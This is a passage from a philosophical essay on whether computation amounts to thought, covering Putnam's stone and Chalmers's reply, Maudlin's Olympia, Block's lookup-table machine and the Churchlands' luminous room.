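Chalmers replies that the stone doesn't implement the machine. It only passes through a series of states that somebody has labelled to match one run of the machine, which is much less than behaving as the machine does.

If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the stone might have cooled and never reached 20.2 degrees. The stone went from B to A only because the weather allowed it, whereas a real two-state machine goes from B to A reliably, however it came to be in B.

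A machine's table may also cover states that never come up. Suppose the machine has two more states, C and D, and alternates between them if it starts in C. To implement this larger machine, an object must have some state that counts as C, and it must be such that it would go from C to D. Putnam's method doesn't match C and D to anything in the stone. Chalmers remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it wouldn't think, because it could never go through a different sequence.

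He then shows that Putnam could easily fix both problems. The object needs a clock, which is any part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is any part that keeps whatever setting it has. Most objects probably contain both. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial. Successive states of the clock count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The dial may stay at 1 forever, but if it had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D, as the table requires.

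So Putnam was nearly right about machines that receive no input. Chalmers concludes that they are too simple to describe a mind, because such a machine can follow only one path once it starts, whereas a person's next thought depends on what she sees and hears.

The result changes when the machine has inputs. Suppose the two-state machine has a button and stays in its current state while somebody holds it down. An object whose clock keeps ticking, such as a stone, will still go from A to B with the button down, so it does not implement this machine.

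Even this fails to distinguish some machines that behave alike but compute differently. One machine might answer 0 to every number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. Only the second tests for primes. Chalmers proves that if the first machine also had a dial and kept a record of all its inputs, it would count as implementing the second, because the record would give it enough distinct states to label as the second machine's states. By the same reasoning, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera.

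His remedy is to require separate parts. He describes a mind's computation as a machine whose overall state is a list of values, one for each part, like the symbols in the cells of a Turing machine's tape. Each part's next value depends on the present values of the others. An object implements this machine only if each part corresponds to a different region of the object, and changing a region's state has the effects that the table gives for changing that part. A brain has billions of neurons that affect one another in this way. A stone does not have such a structure, however we label its temperatures.

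Chalmers argues that a person who can't see, hear or move can still meet this standard, even though she has no inputs or outputs. He says that if signals did reach her visual cortex, they would change what happened next, and that her brain has the required internal structure in any case.

Chalmers admits that the definition still counts some objects as implementations when it shouldn't. In principle, an object could qualify if each of its parts kept a record of the past states of all the parts. With three parts, such an object would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so it couldn't exist for long in our universe. Chalmers still believes that it shouldn't count, but he leaves it to others to find the condition that would exclude it.

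Searle might not object to any of this. He said that a tighter definition of computation, one requiring causal relations among the states, could probably block the conclusion that every wall runs every program. His deeper complaint was that something is a symbol only to somebody who treats it as one. A voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because people assign it that role, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks.

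Chalmers replies that it is an objective fact whether an object's parts affect one another in the pattern a program requires, even though people can choose which of several programs to describe it as running. This seems right if "symbol" is used in Turing's thin sense, for anything the machine can write and erase. Either way, Searle's complaint doesn't support panpsychism. If nothing computes without an observer, a stone in an empty desert isn't computing, and line 4 is true only in a sense that can't give the stone a mind of its own.

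A different difficulty is that a single object might have more than one mind. Chalmers accepts that one computer running two suitable programs would probably have two minds. The philosopher Shagrir argues that, on the available theories of implementation, the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. That would be strange, but it would add minds only to a few complicated objects, not to stones.

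Chalmers's reply supports the restricted claim much more than the unrestricted one. He was defending the claim that certain complex computations are enough for a mind, and he showed that stones don't perform them. But he concedes that every object implements a trivial machine with one state, and that most implement one with two. A stone warms in the sun and cools in the shade, and would do so in any sequence of sun and shade. If sun and shade are its inputs, it reliably implements a machine with two states, "warm" and "cool".

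The unrestricted claim is that any symbol manipulation, however trivial, is thinking. A stone therefore thinks, unless there is some reason to deny that its states are symbols. One could require symbols to be tokens that a mechanism writes and reads, which would exclude the stone's warmth. But the metal strip in an old thermostat also just responds to warmth. If the thermostat counts because its makers gave the contact a purpose, then thinking depends on what the makers had in mind. Without appealing to their purposes, it is hard to see how to count the thermostat and exclude the stone.

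### Whether unused possibilities can matter

Chalmers's defence depends on what an object *would* do in circumstances that may never arise. Several critics have asked how this could affect whether the object has a mind, when what it actually does is the same either way.

Mark Bishop, who worked on cybernetics at the University of Reading, argues the point further in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), using the example of a robot. He called an earlier version of this argument "Dancing with Pixies". He gives up Putnam's claim that a stone implements every machine, and claims only that a stone can go through the same states as a machine does during a particular run whose inputs are known in advance. He illustrates this with a machine described by Turing, a wheel that turns by a third of a circle every second unless a brake is on. If nobody knows whether the brake will be on, a description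 of the wheel has to cover both possibilities at each step. If the brake is known to be off throughout, the description is just the sequence of positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer could match that sequence with suitable labels.

Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs, and that it is looking at a red square that never changes. At each point where the program could branch, Bishop deletes a branch that the robot doesn't take. After enough deletions, the robot can follow only a single sequence of states. It still reports a red square, and everything inside it happens as before. If the branches matter, its experience of red must have faded or stopped at some point. But each deletion removed only instructions that the robot never carried out. Bishop concludes that the deletions can't affect the experience, so a single sequence of states is enough. He also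 holds that any physical object can supply such a sequence, which means that if the robot has experiences, every other physical object does too.

Bishop anticipates the reply that the trimmed robot no longer responds to what it sees. If the original robot's camera broke, so that its memory always held an image of a red square, it too would stop responding to its surroundings. But its program would be intact and would receive the same numbers as usual. Bishop thinks the robot's experience must be unchanged, as when a person hallucinates something red.

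The weakest part of the argument is the move from the trimmed robot to the stone. Even after the deletions, each state of the robot's circuits causes the next by the same electrical process as before. The stone's states follow one another because of the weather or some internal clock, and only the labels connect them with the program. Someone could agree that unused branches make no difference to experience and still hold that the states that occur must cause one another in the right way. Bishop would answer that a counting machine also moves reliably from each state to the next. But it does so by counting, and nothing in it corresponds to the separate parts of the robot's program and their effects on one another.

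Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, avoids this weakness by describing a machine that satisfies all the conditions about what would have happened. He starts with an ordinary computer called Klara. It can be clockwork, and its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Suppose that when Klara runs a certain program on certain data, it has a conscious experience such as a toothache. Maudlin then looks for a machine that does as little as possible while running the same program on the same data.

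He first rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. If she visits a trough twice, he places a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. An arm can then travel along the row from left to right, filling and emptying the correct troughs as it passes. It makes all the changes Klara would make, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained at the start. Anyone who thinks consciousness comes from computing has to say that the arm alone isn't conscious, because it is hardly computing anything.

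Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and chains each float to a separate copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds motionless. If the water in a trough isn't at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara starts running from the right point in the program, and the arm stops. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, would now respond correctly to any data, so it is running the program. But with the original data, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. The arm simply moves along the row, as it did before Maudlin added the copies.

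So surrounding the arm with idle machinery makes it conscious. Maudlin finds this incredible because he thinks a person's experience at a given time depends on what is physically happening at that time. He gives two variations that make it even harder to believe. In the first, somebody slides a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without touching anything. The copies would now jam if the floats ever released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program and her toothache should stop. In the second, the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. At some moment the toothache disappears, though nothing in the machine has moved differently.

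Maudlin's Olympia and Bishop's robot raise the same problem, but they draw different conclusions. Bishop argues that if programs give rise to experience, then everything has it. Maudlin instead concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for a mind, and that the causes actually at work must also matter. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, provided its parts actually affect one another as neurons do.

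Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computations that actually take place. She argues that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible once the two are separated. This suggests that believers in computation could require the program's steps to actually cause one another. Olympia's arm would not meet this requirement, even with all the copies of Klara in place, because the water in one trough doesn't affect what the arm does at the next. But then whether something is thinking would no longer depend only on which program it is running. Klein (2019) connects Maudlin's work with what he calls "exploding implementation" arguments, a family that includes Putnam's stone.

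This all concerns consciousness, and thinking may be different. Intelligence and understanding depend partly on what someone is able to do, whereas a conscious experience such as a toothache happens at a particular time. A woman who has memorised a famous chess game might meet an opponent who happens to play the other side's moves exactly. Her moves would be brilliant, but whether she was playing chess or reciting would depend on what she would do if he made a different move. In this case, it seems right that possibilities that never arise should matter.

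Maudlin considers this and isn't satisfied. Intelligence may be a capacity, he replies, but people also solve particular problems intelligently. If Olympia solves one intelligently with her copies ready to run, sliding in the pieces of metal would mean that she solves it stupidly, though she does exactly the same things. The chess example doesn't fully answer him, because a woman reciting moves is remembering them instead of weighing them up, so what goes on in her head is also different. But the example does show that the case for ignoring unused possibilities is weaker for thinking than for pain. Since the unrestricted claim is about thinking, its defenders can use Chalmers's conditions with more confidence than a theorist of consciousness can.

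### Experience everywhere and thought everywhere

Some philosophers are willing to accept minds in very unlikely places. Hauser said that his calculator thinks, and Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, takes seriously the idea that a thermostat has experiences. He considers ever simpler systems, from people through fish and slugs to thermostats, and sees no obvious point at which experience would disappear. He speculates that there may be some experience wherever there is information. A thermostat has only three relevant states, so its experience would be extremely simple, with perhaps only three different qualities and no thoughts about the room's temperature.

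This suggestion is about experience and doesn't imply that thermostats think. Most philosophers who now call themselves panpsychists hold a view like this, usually for reasons unrelated to computers. The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that experience is certainly real and, if everything is physical, must be physical too. He can't see how it could arise from ingredients that had none, so he concludes that the basic constituents of matter involve experience. Philip Goff, another British philosopher, stresses that physics describes what matter does and leaves open what it is in itself. The brain is the only piece of matter that people know from the inside, and it has experiences. Goff thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has an inner nature of the same general kind.

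Neither argument implies that stones think. An electron's experience, if it has any, would be unimaginably simple and involve no beliefs or sums. Panpsychists can also deny that a stone as a whole experiences anything, just as a crowd of people with feelings need not have a feeling of its own. They then face the difficult problem of explaining why the particles in a brain form a single subject when the particles in a stone don't.

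Philosophers sometimes use "panexperientialism" for the view that experience is everywhere, and "pancognitivism" for the view that thought is. The unrestricted claim, together with line 4, leads to pancognitivism, which hardly anybody defends. One can hold either view without the other. Panexperientialists such as Strawson and Goff can believe that calculators don't think, and somebody who accepts the unrestricted claim can believe that calculators and stones think without experiencing anything. So the respectability of panpsychism in recent philosophy does little to support the unrestricted claim.

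### Whether the conclusion refutes the claim

The fact that a conclusion sounds absurd isn't much of an argument against it. Maudlin makes this point about Searle's water pipes and computers built from old beer cans. He shares the feeling that such things couldn't be conscious, but he can't think of a reason to trust that feeling, since it is equally mysterious how electrical impulses in a brain could produce a toothache. It is reasonable to be similarly cautious about dismissing the idea that thermostats think.

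If line 4 is true in Putnam's strong form, though, a stone runs every program at once. So if running programs is thinking, the stone would be planning a chess move and deciding what to have for lunch, and so would every chair. Saying that a woman is thinking about lunch then couldn't explain why she goes to the fridge, because the chair she was sitting on would be thinking about lunch too, and it stays where it is. Thoughts that explain nothing about what anyone does are hardly thoughts, so at least one of the premises must be false. Line 4 is the obvious one to give up, because Chalmers has shown that labelling a stone's states doesn't make it run a program.

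Under his stricter standard, the unrestricted claim has a milder consequence. A stone that warms and cools has at most one or two tiny thoughts, and calculators have rather more. This isn't contradictory, and people have accepted stranger things, such as that a falling apple pulls the whole Earth upwards. They believe that because Newton's theory of gravity, which implies it, also correctly predicts the tides and the orbits of the planets. The unrestricted claim has no comparable successes. The best case for it comes from arithmetic, which people already regarded as a kind of thinking when a person does it. Nobody thought of getting warm in the sun that way, and calling it thinking doesn't help explain anything the stone does.

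## Whether a large enough amount of symbol manipulation must be thinking

People who don't want to credit calculators and stones with thought often say that these things do too little. A calculator needs few steps for a sum, and a stone that warms and cools has only two states, whereas a brain has billions of neurons that affect one another. Perhaps symbol manipulation becomes thinking when there is enough of it, as a hill becomes a mountain when it is high enough. This is the version of the threshold claim that concerns amount rather than speed.

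The claim is that a large enough amount of any kind of symbol manipulation must be thinking, so it would be refuted by one kind that never becomes thinking in any amount. But the counterexample has to work for every threshold a defender might name. If a critic shows only that a machine with a billion parts doesn't think, the defender can reply that thinking takes a trillion parts.

### Four ways to measure amount

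The amount of symbol manipulation could mean the size of a machine's memory, the number of rules it follows, the total number of steps it has taken, or the number of steps it needs for a single task. These measures can give very different results.

Suppose two machines can each add any two numbers of up to ten digits. The first works through the columns from the right, using rules that would fit on a postcard. The second stores the answer to every such sum and looks up the one it needs. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers, so it needs 10²⁰ entries, each of which is in effect a separate rule. Both machines give the same answers, but the second is far bigger by the first two measures, even though it does no adding.

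A digital clock is the opposite case. It needs little memory and few rules, but if it counts seconds, it takes more than three billion steps in a century. If total steps were the right measure, whether a machine was thinking would depend on its age. A clock might pass the threshold overnight and start thinking, while doing exactly what it did before.

The number of steps for a single task is a more promising measure, because it at least describes what the machine is doing at the time, but needing more steps is often a sign of less intelligence. Someone looking for a word in a dictionary with 100,000 entries could read from the first page until she found it. It would be cleverer to open the dictionary in the middle, see which half the word is in, and keep halving what is left, because that takes at most 17 looks.

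### Newell and Simon on sufficient size

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), is the best-known claim connecting computers, size and intelligence. They claimed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that has the same scope as human action, suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings.

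A physical symbol system holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures that Newell and Simon call expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. The definition depends on two further notions:

- Designation: an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
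- Interpretation: a system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

For example, a file name designates a file, because a computer that has the name can open or change the file. The word "print" in a program designates a process, and the computer interprets the word by printing something.

Newell and Simon add five requirements. A symbol can designate any expression. Each process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it. The machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them. The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

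A plain pocket calculator fails most of these tests. It can hold only a few numbers. Its procedure for adding is part of its wiring, and it cannot write down a description of that procedure, change it, or combine it with others. Newell and Simon say the systems they have in mind closely resemble general-purpose computers, so Hauser's laptop would qualify but his calculator would not.

So the hypothesis doesn't imply that calculators think. It doesn't imply that every laptop thinks either, because by "sufficient" Newell and Simon mean that any physical symbol system "of sufficient size can be organized further" to show general intelligence. Size makes the right organisation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Similarly, any large enough supply of bricks can be made into a cathedral, but a builder still has to put them in the right places.

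This also clears up how literally to take Newell's reported view that being a physical computer is necessary and sufficient for thinking. In 1976, at least, he and Simon claimed only that such a machine has the *means* for intelligence. They remarked that intelligent behaviour is too hard to produce for just any system to show it, and they presented their hypothesis as an empirical one that might be false. It is a version of the restricted claim with a minimum size added. Because it is about intelligent behaviour, someone like Searle could accept all of it and still deny that the machine understands anything.

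### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) came closer to the threshold claim when he compared minds with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that minds respond to ideas in a similar way. Most are "subcritical", so an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and may respond with a whole theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

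The philosopher J. R. Lucas took this to mean that thinking is a matter of complexity. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he granted that greater complexity often brings differences in kind, and that a complicated enough machine might begin to have a mind of its own. He said its makers would then have created a mind, much as parents do, but it would no longer be a machine in the relevant sense, because nobody could understand what it did from the workings of its parts.

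Lucas's reply is mostly about what to call the result. If a very complicated set of valves and relays could think, that would matter a great deal, whether or not we still called it a machine. He is more helpful when he says that such a machine would do intelligent things that were neither random nor programmed into it. This is a condition on what the machine does, so even a machine as big as a city could fail to meet it.

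Turing's comparison also supports less than Lucas suggests. Turing believed that most people's minds are subcritical, but he surely didn't mean that most people can't think. In his comparison, the critical size separates fertile minds from less fertile ones, and minds below it still think. He also warned that the comparison wasn't a convincing argument.

The physics also doesn't help the threshold claim, since critical size exists only for the right material in the right arrangement. A heap of lead will never start a chain reaction, however large it is, because its atoms don't split and release neutrons in the way needed. Uranium spread thinly over a field won't start one either.

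Turing thought a machine would need only modest storage to do well in his test. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the lower end. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ to do well, at least against a blind opponent. By his figures, the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds twice that much. He also thought machines were probably fast enough already.

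Turing therefore saw the problem as mainly one of programming. Sixty people working at his rate of about a thousand digits of program a day might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. Neither the estimate nor the proposal would make sense if he had believed that a large enough memory was sufficient, since filling it with the encyclopedia would then have been enough.

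### Calculators that never stop

The threshold claim is weak when applied to the simplest kind of symbol manipulation. Suppose a pocket calculator does 1,000 additions a second and never wears out. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations every second. The calculator would need 10¹² seconds, or about 31,700 years, to do that many additions.

The last addition is no different from the first. The calculator hasn't kept its earlier results, learned anything from them or gained any new ability. Hauser would say that it is thinking at the end, but he would say the same of its first sum, so the 31,700 years make no difference. If the first addition wasn't thinking, it is hard to see why the last one would be. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the calculator could reach it by running for longer.

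A trillion calculators, each doing 1,000 additions a second, would complete 10¹⁵ additions in one second, so a defender couldn't object that the work is done too slowly. At 50 grams each, they would weigh 50 million tonnes, which is impractical but physically possible. If they aren't connected, each calculator does exactly what it would do alone.

The same is true of memory. Turing measured storage capacity so that the capacities of separate machines add up. The computer at Manchester in 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, so around 6,000 copies of it would have had the 10⁹ that Turing thought enough for his test. They would have had this total even in separate buildings with no cables between them, but nobody would expect the unconnected machines to hold a conversation together.

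The defender could answer that unconnected machines don't make a single system, and that all the steps must belong to one task. This is reasonable, but a calculator with a long enough display can meet that requirement by repeatedly adding 1 to its previous result. Counting to 10¹⁵ this way is a single task with 10¹⁵ steps, each dependent on the one before it, yet the calculator is still just a counter.

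She might then require the steps to be more varied, or to affect one another in more complicated ways. That may well be right, but she would be asking for a certain kind of symbol manipulation, and so would have replaced the threshold claim with the restricted one.

### Block's table of conversations

A counter is easy to dismiss because its output is dull. A machine that uses vast resources and also talks like a person would be a harder case. The philosopher Ned Block describes one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It uses a lookup table, a program that stores an answer for every possible input and only retrieves it.

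Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and so on.

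This machine would talk for an hour about anything as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves show only how well the grandmasters play.

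Block rejects the objection that the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers. He replies that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and it could then find answers that none of them had thought of. Its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that a machine imitating Aunt Bertha would also have to imitate her timing. She would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, but a table can supply either answer immediately. To be convincing, the machine would have to store a suitable pause with each reply and wait that long before answering, so that it appeared to be thinking.

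The table would be far too big to build. The 26 letters and a space alone can form 27²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶, strings of 200 characters, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10²⁶² would remain. McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. Even with one string in each cubic Planck length, the universe could hold only a tiny fraction of them. Block's own rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

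The computer scientist Stuart Shieber considers this a serious problem for Block. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he argues that such a machine couldn't pass Turing's test. He calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and concluded that a machine relying on memorised answers could last a few seconds at most (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). If he is right, anything that actually talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up its replies.

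Block says that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. A defender of the threshold claim could avoid the example by limiting her claim to machines that could exist. But she would still have to deal with the calculators, which require only time and money.

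Others have offered different explanations of what is wrong with the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. Block quotes Newell and Simon's remark that the task of intelligence is to prevent the explosive growth of search, where each extra step in a problem multiplies the possibilities to examine. Newell and Simon might say that the machine does the opposite, since its table lists all of those possibilities.

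Block's machine again shows how far the measures of amount can differ. If it searches a list of 10²⁸⁶ strings from the beginning, it may need that many comparisons to find a match. He describes a second version that arranges the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each thing the person might say. This version follows a string of 200 characters through the tree one character at a time, making at most 27 comparisons per character, or 5,400 in all. The two versions could give identical replies. Block thinks neither is more intelligent, which is hard to dispute, even though the list version may do about 10²⁸² times as much work.

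McDermott isn't convinced that the table is unintelligent. He thinks people focus on the simple program that searches the table when they should consider the whole table. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that accurately models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle work out all its replies in advance and store them, as programmers sometimes do to make a program faster. The resulting table would be an optimised version of the original program. McDermott argues that anybody who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too.

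This challenge to Block is fair but not decisive. A recording of a concert preserves what the orchestra played, but the machine that plays it back isn't performing the music. The table might similarly preserve the results of thinking without thinking itself. McDermott could answer that the table, unlike a recording, can respond to requests, and does so sensibly whatever they are. Whether retrieving a stored reply can ever be thinking remains disputed.

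The threshold claim fails whichever of them is right. A second table could have as many entries as the first, of the same lengths, but filled with random letters. A machine that searched it in the same way and with the same number of steps would do as much symbol manipulation by every measure, but it would answer "How are you?" with "qzv mmpt". If Aunt Bertha's table thinks, it does so because of what its entries are and where they came from, and the random table's entries differ in both respects.

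Block describes another machine that uses endless calculation instead of endless storage. It starts with the position and speed of every particle in a person's body and works out how they will all move, including the particles in her typing fingers. The machine could therefore type whatever she would have typed. Even when she would be doing philosophy, Block thinks the machine is not, because it is only calculating the paths of particles.

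Many people who accept the computational theory of mind would say that a machine thinks if it calculates the movements of every particle in a person, since it tracks everything that happens among her neurons. But they would have to say that it thinks because those particles make up a person, not because of the amount of symbol manipulation, since a machine would do just as much to calculate the movements of the same number of particles in a sack of flour.

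### What greater size can change

These examples don't show that amount is unimportant. No single neuron thinks, yet a person with billions of them does, so things that don't think can add up to something that does. Large language models have gained abilities as their makers enlarged them, including some that smaller versions hardly showed. Just as a traffic jam takes more than a few cars, anything like human thought might well require a great deal of symbol manipulation.

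People's reactions to small examples may also be a poor guide to large ones. Searle asks readers to picture a man with a rule book, and they naturally picture something like a thick dictionary. A book that let the man answer any question in Chinese would have to be enormously more complex, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a system like that. The Churchlands make a similar point about speed with the example of a man waving a magnet in a dark room, who produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light because he waves it too slowly. Similarly, someone who looked at one neuron under a microscope would be unlikely to guess what a brain could do.

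Stevan Harnad compares the systems reply to Searle with a claim that "more of the same", whether more complexity, capacity or speed, will add up to understanding, and he regards this as hand-waving.

Harnad's complaint is a little unfair to the systems reply, which says that understanding belongs to the whole system and doesn't need to claim that size alone produces it. The complaint is a much better objection to the threshold claim. More of the same does sometimes produce something new, as in an atomic pile, but physicists can explain why. Each split atom releases several neutrons, and in a larger pile fewer of them escape before they hit another atom. There is no comparable explanation of how another billion additions would bring a calculator closer to understanding.

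In the examples of useful growth, greater size also has its effect through the way the parts work together. The neurons in a brain are connected, and cars jam because they get in one another's way. Makers of language models train them as well as enlarging them, and an untrained model of the same size produces nonsense. So intuitions about small systems deserve some suspicion, but that isn't evidence for the opposite view. If people can't trust their feelings about enormous systems, that includes the feeling that an enormous system must be thinking.

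### The paradox of the heap

Defenders of the threshold claim can't say exactly how many steps are enough, but that doesn't show that no number is enough. An objector might argue that one addition isn't thinking and that one more never makes the difference, so no number of additions is thinking. This argument has the same form as the heap paradox, which is usually credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. In the paradox, one grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap.

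That argument must be wrong, since it would also show that there are no heaps, and heaps obviously exist. Philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know, and others think something can be a heap to a greater or lesser degree. On either view, being unable to identify a precise cut-off doesn't refute the threshold claim, just as being unsure whether viruses are alive doesn't show that nothing is.

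The paradox also works in reverse, as an equally bad argument that leads towards panpsychism. A woman working out a sum is thinking, and she would still be thinking if her brain did one step fewer. Removing one step at a time in this way implies that a calculator thinks, and so does a stone. The same reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair wouldn't be bald after losing all of it. There may be creatures or machines about which nobody can say whether they think, but that is no reason to conclude that a thermostat thinks.

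The comparison with heaps supports the threshold claim less well in another respect. Each grain added to a pile brings it a little closer to being a heap, though arrangement matters as well as number, since a million grains scattered along a beach aren't a heap. A boundary can be blurred only if things can approach it gradually, and the calculator that has been adding for 31,700 years is no more like a thinker than it was on the first day.

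## Whether a very slow system could think

Even if taking more steps doesn't turn symbol manipulation into thinking, taking them faster might. The Chinese room is a good test of this because the man in it would be extremely slow. Suppose an answer in Chinese takes as many steps as a brain performs in one second, which we earlier estimated at roughly 10¹⁵. If he followed one rule a second and never slept, each answer would take him about 32 million years. With a program that needed only a billion steps per answer, it would still take him about 32 years. Searle's story doesn't mention this, and readers probably imagine the man taking a few minutes.

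Some critics of Searle think the Chinese room's slowness misleads us, so the room might understand Chinese without our being able to recognise it. Others think intelligence requires sufficient speed, which the room lacks.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes a simpler complaint, that if the room answered too slowly or too quickly, nobody outside would be tempted to think the person inside spoke Chinese, and the thought experiment would lose its point. A room this slow would fail the Turing test, but strong AI is the view that running the right program is enough for a mind, and a man who takes 32 million years still runs the program. Anyone who replies that the program must also run fast agrees with Searle that the program alone isn't enough.

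### The luminous room

*Could a Machine Think?* (1990), by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, compares the Chinese room with an imaginary objection to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the objection, a man waves a magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory the moving magnet should produce light, but the room stays pitch-black, so the objector concludes that electricity and magnetism can't be enough to make light.

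The objector is wrong, because the man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he pumps it once a second, the waves are 300,000 kilometres long, which is most of the way to the Moon. Visible light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. When Maxwell points this out, the objector replies that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light according to the theory. According to the Churchlands, Searle answers complaints about the Chinese room's speed in much the same way, saying that speed is strictly irrelevant and that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. By coincidence, a man who follows one rule a second is slower than the brain by the same factor of about 10¹⁵.

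The psychologist Steven Pinker discusses the example in *How the Mind Works* (1997) and treats speed as the main issue. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that waving the magnet slows the waves until people no longer see them as light, and that Searle has likewise slowed the computations until people no longer think of them as understanding. He thinks that in both cases, trusting our intuitions about the slow version leads us to a false conclusion about the fast one.

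Whether the comparison suggests that the slow room understands Chinese depends on what "light" means. If it means electromagnetic waves of any frequency, the dark room is full of light that human eyes can't detect, and the Chinese room might likewise understand Chinese without our noticing. If it means only waves that people can see, the dark room has none, and the Chinese room might lack understanding until somebody speeds it up. But even on this second meaning, the boundary between visible and invisible waves depends on the observer's eyes. Nothing special happens to a wave at the frequency where it becomes visible to us, and bees see ultraviolet light that we can't.

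The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expect that traditional programs, which apply rules to symbols, are the wrong way to build a mind. But they dispute his premise that syntax (rules about form) is never sufficient for semantics (content). They say the room's apparent lack of understanding doesn't establish this premise, because people have often been unable to imagine things that turned out to be true. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, couldn't make sense of the idea that sound is just compression waves in the air.

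To test how far slowness explains our judgement, suppose the man could follow 10¹⁵ rules a second. He would answer at once, but the characters would still mean nothing to him, so slowness isn't the reason that *he* seems not to understand. It may affect how we judge the whole system more. People would more readily credit a room with understanding if it could keep up with a conversation than if it took longer to reply than our species has existed. The luminous room therefore weakens one reason for rejecting the systems reply, but doesn't give a reason to accept it.

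### Searle's reply about light

Searle answers that the two cases aren't alike. Physics explains causally how electromagnetic radiation produces the known properties of light. Formal symbols, he says, have no physical powers except to cause the next step of the program when the machine is running. He also thinks that waiting for further research, which made sense for light, is pointless here because the only relevant properties of 0s and 1s are abstract ones that we already know.

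The obvious objection is that the symbols in a running computer are physical things, such as voltages. Searle replies that syntax can't cause anything if it is abstract, but that if the word means the hardware, then it does have physical effects, such as the heat and humming noise his own computers give off. He sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But that consciousness would come from what the computer was made of, which according to strong AI doesn't matter.

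This overlooks a third possibility, that a running program has its effects in a similar way to a key. A key opens a lock because of its shape, which has this physical effect whether the key is brass or steel. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, notes that a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2, and describes programming a machine as reorganising how its changes of state depend on one another. This is a physical change in the machine, though machines made of many different materials could undergo it.

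Pinker gives an example of symbols that work like this. A machine scans the rings in a tree stump and burns one mark into a plank for each ring. It then scans a smaller stump, from a tree felled at the same time, and sands off one mark for each of its rings. The number of marks left on the plank is the age of the first tree when the second began to grow. The rings carry information about age, and they affect what the machine does by absorbing the scanner's light. Pinker thinks beliefs are symbols of this sort in the brain.

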